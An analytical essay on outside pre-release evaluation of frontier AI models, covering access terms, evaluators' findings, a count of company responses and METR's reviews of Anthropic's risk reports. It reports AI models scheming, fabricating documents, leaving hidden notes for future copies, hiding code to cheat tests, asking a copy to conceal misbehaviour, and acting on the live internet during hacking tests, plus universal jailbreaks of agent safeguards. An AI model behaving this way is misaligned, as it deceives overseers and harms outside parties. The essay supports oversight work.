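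The paper describes AL1 evaluators as lacking the time to repeat tests or design their own, but its table gives them the same 20 business days as AL2, so the levels need some clarifying. The paper also warns against treating access, time and information as interchangeable. More information can help a team use a short period well, but some hidden flaws are very hard to find without white-box access, however much the company discloses about its data.

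### Documented conditions, 2025 to 2026

Companies rarely publish all of these conditions for a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing durations disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the initial research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The table combines that list with METR's reports, the paper by Charnock and colleagues, and OpenAI's statements about its terms. A dash means that these sources don't give the condition.

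| Release | Evaluator | Access before release | Checkpoint | Reasoning visible | Company reviewed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | — | — | — |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier version | — | — |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Early versions and launch candidates | — | Approval required |
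| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Early version | — | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early, then final | Yes | Approval required |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | — | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | — | — | — |
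| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | — | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | — | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Two versions | — | — |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions | — | OpenAI's general terms require approval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | — | Final and "railfree" | Yes | Approval required |

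The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card and METR's report, and they agree if OpenAI counted working days. None of the documented periods in the table reaches the 20 business days required even for AL1, the lowest of the three access levels. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included only six weekdays. The table may not be representative, because it covers only releases with a published duration, but Brundage and colleagues found more generally that outside access rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. They also note that some companies, including Google DeepMind, typically don't name their outside testers.

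Evaluators did not clearly get more time when it was harder to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic had found hard to rule out as having reached its AI research threshold. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. That was the right decision if the alternative was a reassuring result from tests Apollo did not trust, but it meant that Anthropic released the model without Apollo's judgment.

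Some companies gave further details in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. OpenAI reported that outside evaluators of o3 had used versions without filters and helpful-only versions. It did not select the survey's options for further training or access to the model's internals, so in the taxonomy's terms this was black-box access. Evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers, but still had a limit. The longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks.

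Zhipu AI reported more generous terms, with no limit on queries and more than three weeks of access. But it would not name its evaluators and wrote that it "intends" to share the model with them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the evaluators received this access. xAI answered that it had commissioned no independent testing before release.

The survey also asked whether companies keep records of evaluators' queries. An evaluator may want the company to delete them because it could otherwise train a later model on the test questions, even by accident. OpenAI offers to retain no data when this is technically feasible, but says it is not always feasible before a release. METR could see the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only through a connection not covered by this offer.

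OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff review METR's text. METR's informal understanding is that they are checking for confidential information, not approving its conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review for either GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.6 Sol. It acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. "Approval required" in the table therefore describes OpenAI's power over the text and is not evidence that OpenAI used it to soften a finding.

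### Why companies limit access

By default, OpenAI provides models that are public or ready for production. It grants deeper access when an evaluation requires it, with strict security measures for the more sensitive kinds. A helpful-only model would help a malicious or careless tester carry out a cyberattack, and a list of ways around the filters would be valuable to anyone who stole it. Deeper access can also expose trade secrets. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's architecture from its token probabilities. A firm that tests several companies' models might also carry knowledge from one company to another.

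Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these dangers with methods other industries already use. Evaluators can run some grey-box and white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Companies can also set accounts to expire automatically, log what each tester does, and have people read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Some newer privacy technologies need more work. For example, secure enclaves, which let people compute on data without seeing it, still require everyone involved to be online at once.

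In February 2026, METR described the measures it uses to protect confidential information. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff avoid naming the developer even when everyone in the conversation knows who it is. Only researchers working on an evaluation can run the model and see its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

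METR's policy also covers indirect leaks. Staff should not say that METR lacks access to a model, because people could then work out by elimination which models it does have access to. METR warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about matters on which they may have inside information. It uses phishing-resistant logins, approved devices and automatic monitoring for compromised accounts, and it tests or audits its security at least once a year.

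These precautions weaken the argument that outside access is too dangerous, at least for an organisation that can afford them. They also limit what METR's staff can tell the public. Staff must base any comment about an AI company on public information, and the policy discourages sweeping comparisons between developers, even when staff have seen evidence for them.

Launch schedules limit the time available for outside evaluations, and better security at METR would not change that. A longer evaluation takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. Starting earlier avoids the delay, but the company may keep changing the model, so the results may not apply to the version that customers get. Appointing one employee to coordinate with evaluators and agreeing on standard terms in advance would save some time, but neither would extend an evaluation from three working days to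 twenty.

METR has tried to reach conclusions that apply beyond a single launch. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, and estimated an upper limit of about 13 hours for their time horizon. It concluded that risks from automated AI research and from models replicating on their own would remain low if the trend held. That margin of safety may not last. By the following March, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on an expanded set of tasks.

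Developers cannot control access to models whose weights anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluation reports that METR produced without the developers' involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator with enough computing power can study such a model for as long as it likes and by any method, but only after release and without the developer's private information about training.

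### The incidents of summer 2026

Deeper access also brings a risk that the model itself may do harm during the test. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners, AISI and the security firm Irregular, had each found that models in their hacking evaluations had reached the public internet and acted on real systems or services outside the exercise. OpenAI described these incidents as separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

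AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could work more like a human attacker, and had switched off the filters that block hacking. It ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. OpenAI attributed two of them to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another company's models. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

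At Irregular, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One then attacked a real website, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations, notified those affected and added safeguards to its test environment.

OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing but announced no immediate change in what evaluators may do. The review would cover how the company identifies risky evaluations and how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, monitoring, the handling of passwords and other credentials, and the conditions for stopping a test. OpenAI also wanted clearer procedures for reporting incidents, and said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve shared practice.

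The incidents give developers a better reason for caution than the possibility of a leak, because they affected real outsiders. But taking away evaluators' access to models without filters would be a poor remedy, because it would make the tests worse at measuring what an attacker could do. The Hugging Face break-in also shows that a developer's own tests can fail in a similar way. The known causes suggest more specific fixes. Irregular needed to check that its environment was isolated. AISI had told the models which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet, and it identified that omission as a possible cause.

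## What have outside evaluators found, and what did the companies do?

Companies have responded most readily when outsiders found a specific fault that the company could fix without changing its launch plans. They have patched filters, retrained a model and improved an experiment. In the best-documented cases, no company cancelled a launch because of an outsider's finding. Across a much larger set of published findings, researchers could find a specific, credited response to only about one serious finding in seven.

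### Attacks on ChatGPT agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, two months before the company launched ChatGPT agent. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, so under its framework the launch depended on those safeguards.

AISI looked for universal attacks, single methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

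AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent and that OpenAI patched all seven before release. OpenAI also corrected product settings that had let harmful material through unnoticed, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained some of its filters. The newsletter's writer knew of no earlier case in which a government body had directly made a model safer.

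OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the tests. Universal attacks were still possible, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would therefore probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready, though this is an inference, because account bans were switched off during the tests.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. In some circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

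CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent but attacked the released version, so customers may already have been exposed. Its team at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, and changed its mind only after further analysis. Evaluators with just a few days might have stopped there. The flaws endangered the agent's users, a risk that none of OpenAI's capability thresholds covers.

### Apollo's advice not to deploy Claude Opus 4

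Apollo Research gave the bluntest advice of any of these evaluators when it advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "either internally or externally". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that Apollo found this version schemed and deceived more than any other leading model it had encountered. In some tests the model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo advised against deployment even though it did not think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

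Anthropic published the advice in the system card it released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its first card to include a detailed assessment of a model's alignment. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's reply. Anthropic said it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed Apollo's results largely but not entirely to a defect it had not yet fixed when Apollo tested the model. The early version too readily followed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything.

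Anthropic launched a later version, so it did not strictly overrule Apollo, whose advice concerned a version that customers never received. But if the defect explained most but not all of the scheming, the fix might have left some of it in place. Apollo could have checked this by repeating its tests on the final model. A writer in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it strange that Anthropic had not rehired Apollo to do this. If Anthropic did not, customers had only its word that the launched model was better.

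The advice also covered use inside the company. Releasing a corrected model does not address any harm the early version might have done while Anthropic's staff were using it.

### The review of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with downloadable weights, so it cannot patch or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Before the release, outside organisations reviewed OpenAI's attempt to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible.

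METR (2025) was one of the reviewers. OpenAI accepted recommendations about bringing out dangerous abilities or adding tests only if they concerned catastrophic risk and its staff could carry them out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The early results and transcripts METR received came from o4-mini, a different model on which OpenAI had tried the method first.

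METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. They went to OpenAI's researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group. METR later counted how many OpenAI had carried out:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones carried out | All carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
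| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI put the total at nine. The difference may be the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR considered only partly addressed.

One of the recommendations OpenAI adopted was METR's request for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a fault in that test could have affected whether OpenAI rated a model as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, so that gpt-oss had practice at this kind of problem before the test.

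OpenAI was less forthcoming about its decision rule. METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model as High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. METR had originally supported this part of its review by comparing OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, but removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which considers such drafts confidential.

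Of the nine recommendations missing from METR's count, four were for additional tests, two were about elicitation, two were requests for information and one was for a low-priority safeguard. Some of those tests might have mattered, but the 14-day limit had already excluded any that would take longer, such as a laboratory trial with novices.

The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. OpenAI's researchers report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) that it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, and that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The outside reviewers therefore improved an experiment that influenced a release. Their review did not cover every way the weights might become dangerous. OpenAI's threat model assumed an attacker with limited resources,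 and the review did not consider METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on.

### METR's assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Most pre-release evaluations do not end with advice against deployment. METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and OpenAI summarises the results in the model's system card. METR considered it unlikely that GPT-5 would make AI researchers more than ten times faster, seriously mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development or replicate on its own. It expected the same of a better model, as long as the improvement was no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

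METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. It used an AI monitor to check 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. Staff who read runs themselves found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and once correctly identified the METR task it was working on. METR also used its checklist of developer assurances for the first time. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called the evaluation "a big step forward" but expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

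OpenAI released GPT-5 after determining that it was below the High threshold for self-improvement. METR's conclusion gives this only limited support. OpenAI's standard for High is a model as useful as a mid-career engineer, and a model could meet that standard without making anyone ten times faster. OpenAI relied mostly on its own tests. In one, GPT-5 had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, and it scored 2%.

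The security firm Pattern Labs came much closer to testing one of OpenAI's thresholds. GPT-5 solved 17 of its 18 easy hacking challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that the model did not automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or enable the discovery of useful vulnerabilities, which is nearly the wording of OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also determined that GPT-5 was below that threshold. But there were only four hard challenges. If they were a random sample of such challenges, the 95% upper bound on the share that GPT-5 could solve would be 53% (1 − 0.05^(1/4)).

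METR's more basic objection to the timing was that if it had found a serious risk, the best moment to act would already have passed when it received access, because the dangers it studied can arise while a company is using a model internally or if someone steals the weights. METR therefore asked whether a somewhat better model would also be safe. In November 2025, it relied on that earlier analysis when it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the kind of small improvement it had already considered low-risk.

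With GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR could no longer measure the model reliably. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
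|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | — |

Counting cheating as success raised the model's estimated time horizon about 24-fold. Seven months earlier, the same change had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

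METR's judgment that the model was below Critical for self-improvement therefore relied on both the long-term trend and OpenAI's scores. OpenAI determined in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, that the model was also below High in that category. As with GPT-5, METR had given an opinion only on a much higher level of ability.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since the company would then probably notice worse behaviour too. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

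This makes sense, but it makes the evidence hard for METR to interpret. Misbehaviour is a bad sign about the model, but seeing none might mean that the monitoring missed it. METR argued that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot resolve this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. The Hugging Face break-in that summer also showed that noticing misbehaviour does not prevent it.

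METR has since put more emphasis on other kinds of work. Its *Progress Report March – June 2026* describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising, for risks from misalignment, than assessments of one model at its public launch. METR still evaluates individual models, and its *Updates* list includes a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026.

### Two restricted launches

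In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could use the model to secure their software. Withholding a model from the public is a much bigger concession than patching a filter, so it matters whether outside tests contributed to the decision.

AISI's results on simulated networks supported Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, but they may not have caused it. Anthropic could study the same abilities itself, with earlier access and more time, and might have restricted the model without any outside results. METR's time horizon for the model came mainly from software tasks and did not directly address the danger Anthropic was worried about.

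Anthropic's framework does not explain the restriction either, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks and so did not require the company to hold back the model. An outside finding could have influenced that choice, but its influence would not appear in any threshold determination.

OpenAI limited its 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and the government asked it to start with a limited group. OpenAI also told the government who the partners were. An outside body therefore changed the terms of the release, but OpenAI does not cite a particular test result, so an observer cannot tell whether the government was responding to evidence of danger or to something else. OpenAI expected to make the models generally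 available within weeks.

### A count of 1,120 findings

A few well-known cases cannot show how companies usually behave. The largest attempt to find out is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, November 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, divided them into distinct findings, and looked for public evidence that a company or policymaker had responded.

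| Category | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 | — |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Of these, no qualifying company response | 154 | 86.0% of the 179 |
| Of these, a qualifying company response | 25 | 14.0% of the 179 |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of the 211 |
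| Adverse findings followed by binding action | 1 | 0.5% of the 211 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. This standard is sensible because a company cannot easily dismiss a danger recognized in its own policy or a competitor's. The researchers then applied their predefined criteria for significant risk.

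To qualify, a company's response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and it had to be proportionate to the finding. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

These rules would give mixed results when applied to the release cases. OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT agent appear to meet all the conditions, since the company described the fixes and credited both government institutes. Apollo's warning is harder to classify. Anthropic published it and described the defect behind most of the results, but also said that its own staff had already seen similar behaviour. Coders might therefore disagree about whether the correction was a response to Apollo or one Anthropic would have made anyway.

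The restriction on Mythos Preview was specific, but it would count only if Anthropic had attributed it to an outside finding. The gpt-oss review would probably not appear among the adverse findings, because METR criticised an experiment and did not find a dangerous ability, even though OpenAI changed the experiment as a result.

### How far the 86% can be trusted

The count does not show that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. A company may fix a fault without saying so, perhaps because the details would help attackers or because its lawyers advise against admitting a mistake. It may also describe the fix without crediting the outsider who found the fault.

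Suppose that companies acted adequately on a share *r* of the 179 findings, and that they documented and credited a share *d* of those actions. The researchers would then see a response to *r* × *d* of the findings, which came to 14%. The true response rate depends entirely on the unknown value of *d*:

| Share of responses documented and credited (*d*) | True response rate (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
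| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

The count alone is therefore compatible with any response rate from 14% upwards, though the extremes are unlikely. Companies sometimes have good reasons for not disclosing a response, so *d* is probably below 100%. But they also gain from showing that they listen to outsiders, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, so it would be surprising if they had acted on every finding and publicised only one action in seven. Even the 14% relies on companies' own accounts, and a documented fix may not work.

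The 86% figure also combines findings that reached the company before launch with findings that came later. Many of the findings concern models that had already been released, particularly those from academics, who often have no access before launch. These findings could not have influenced the original release decision. The company might still add a filter or restrict access, but it might also wait and correct the problem in its next model, where the fix is harder to trace to the original finding. If the model's weights are public, the company may have no effective remedy. Measuring how outside evidence affects releases would require a separate response rate for findings that reached the company before launch.

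Evaluators don't publish all their findings, so the public record can misrepresent how companies respond. Companies look less responsive than they are when the record omits problems they fixed quickly and privately after a private warning, and more responsive when it omits private warnings they disregarded. Published reports don't show which happens more often.

Some of the coding also requires judgment, since reasonable people might disagree about whether a response is proportionate. The 154 findings may include cases in which a company responded but the researchers considered the response inadequate. They also don't represent 154 separate decisions, because reports averaged 2.5 findings each and a company's failure to respond to one report could account for several findings.

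These objections weaken the claim that companies usually ignore outsiders much more than they weaken Casper and colleagues' actual conclusion, that there is limited public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways others can attribute and verify. If a company fixes a fault without announcing it, its users may be safer, but the evaluator cannot check the fix and other developers cannot learn from it. The researchers compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up. By that standard, missing documentation is a failure even when the company has fixed the fault.

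Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. This may reflect a lack of legal powers as much as a lack of interest. Companies were therefore free to decide whether to act on nearly all of these findings.

### What the individual cases add

The cases are a poor sample because OpenAI itself published the accounts of its work with AISI and CAISI, and a company is more likely to describe a collaboration that went well. The cases still show some things that a count of responses cannot.

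A count of company responses doesn't show whether each finding came early enough to be useful. AISI started two months before launch and kept testing as OpenAI changed the safeguards. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and believed the best time to deal with any serious risk had passed. If both had reported a danger and OpenAI had responded, the count would treat the two responses alike, though only AISI's timing let the company fix and retest its safeguards before anyone was exposed.

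In these cases, companies also accepted some kinds of change more readily than others. OpenAI repaired software flaws in a day and carried out all four of METR's urgent recommendations about elicitation. But when METR asked what result would lead OpenAI to rate a model High, it got no usable answer. A clear criterion would have made it easier for outsiders to show that OpenAI's determination was wrong, and so would have limited the company's freedom at the next launch. Two refusals to share a rule are weak evidence of a general pattern, but OpenAI's stated reason, that it judges all the evidence together, would apply equally to every later model.

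A count of companies' responses misses reassuring findings, because they don't require a response. METR's report on GPT-5 may have made OpenAI more confident about launching, or it may equally have made no difference, because the company's own tests pointed the same way. It is also unclear whether Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 influenced Anthropic, which says the warning largely matched what it already knew. AISI's universal attacks are the clearest example of outsiders making a difference, since OpenAI credits the institute with finding the weaknesses and describes the repairs that followed.

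## What happens when outsiders review the company's own risk assessment?

In an external review, outsiders read a company's written argument that its models are safe enough, ask for the evidence behind it, and judge whether the conclusion follows. They do not have to run the model. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all on reports by Anthropic.

Outside reviews of a company's risk assessment became more important as test results became less conclusive. Once Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous research, the company based its determination for Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of its own staff. To check such a determination, an outsider has to check the survey. Reviews also became more important because attention had turned to dangers inside the company, and an evaluator cannot examine a company's monitoring by sending the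 model questions.

Some pre-release evaluations now look much like reviews. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied most of the evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran only a few tests of its own.

### The pilot review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report, its first of this kind, as practice for duties its policy might later impose. They examined nine ways such sabotage could happen, including tampering with the training data of later models. They also claimed that, in general, Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably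 hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy of the report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from alignment assessments and the evidence behind an earlier threshold determination. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assurances and answered follow-up questions, including one about whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, but the reviewers had to take many of these answers on trust.

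METR graded each claim on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. It reserved the label "critical" for problems that would make it reject the report's conclusion, and found none. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on a bad aim by something like instinct, without writing anything about it, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would miss it. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low.

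The review had much of its effect before it was published. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by then. METR also compared the full report with the public version, which outside readers could not do. It found that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and that the reasons for them were good.

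### The staff survey of February 2026

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any of Anthropic's less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, which Anthropic treated as an early indicator for other fields.

For the first step, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, critiques the survey question by question.

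The survey's most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic would therefore have had the same result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 45% or at zero. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees surveyed did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it read only summaries of the exchanges. But following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even without pressure, because employees who misread the question get a chance to correct an alarming answer but not a reassuring one.

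The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. The survey's opening line described it to employees as a main input for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the next set of safeguards. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can answer such questions accurately, based on its controlled trials of how much AI helps software developers. It considered the small sample a lesser problem.

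One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told the reviewers that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still stated in its Risk Report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR pointed out that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not say. A single answer would not change the average much, but Anthropic had presented the result as unanimous.

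METR also found gaps in the argument around the survey. It thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, but wanted Anthropic to justify the claim. METR lacked the expertise to assess whether this held for weapons or hacking. It also objected that a model could be dangerous without replacing researchers. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

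The grades in the updated version of the review, slightly shortened, were:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
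| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, it must report more fully | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |

METR accepted the third claim, the report's main conclusion, based on other evidence. It had measured the model's abilities itself, and by the time it finished the review, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for nearly three months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also sent some unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the Risk Report alone.

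METR's agreement is therefore a limited endorsement. It supports the belief that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but not that Anthropic had shown this. Part of the evidence that the model was safe to release is the absence of harm afterward, which Anthropic could not have known about when it made the decision. No company can plan to use such evidence for its next model, because if that model is dangerous, the evidence will be the harm it causes.

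### Two versions of the May review

METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two finished versions on 27 April. The original version assesses the Risk Report as it then stood. The updated version assesses it as METR expected Anthropic to revise it, and omits two complaints. One, which METR had rated significant, concerned the missing answer. The other, a minor one, was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools, which made the survey result sound slightly stronger. Both versions keep the criticisms of the survey's design and of the argument, because rewording the report could not fix a survey that people had already answered.

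In the summary of its original review, METR raises a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated summary it raises none, and the explanation is in a footnote and an appendix, so a reader who opens only that version could miss the original problem. METR recommends reading the original, which seems right. Keeping both versions rewards the company for correcting its text and preserves the record of what was wrong with it. METR (2026) had also written two versions in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

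Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, though METR described Anthropic's editorial control as mainly a way to remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might well have noticed a veto. METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

METR published its review nine weeks after starting it. By then, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and none of METR's conclusions applied to it.

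### The dispute over the early warning threshold

Anthropic published its next Risk Report, a 186-page document, in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

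METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report, with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal copy of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it. For the section on automated research, METR saw the private version of the report and extensive unpublished data that it had obtained for a separate study of research acceleration. Anthropic could redact this second review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

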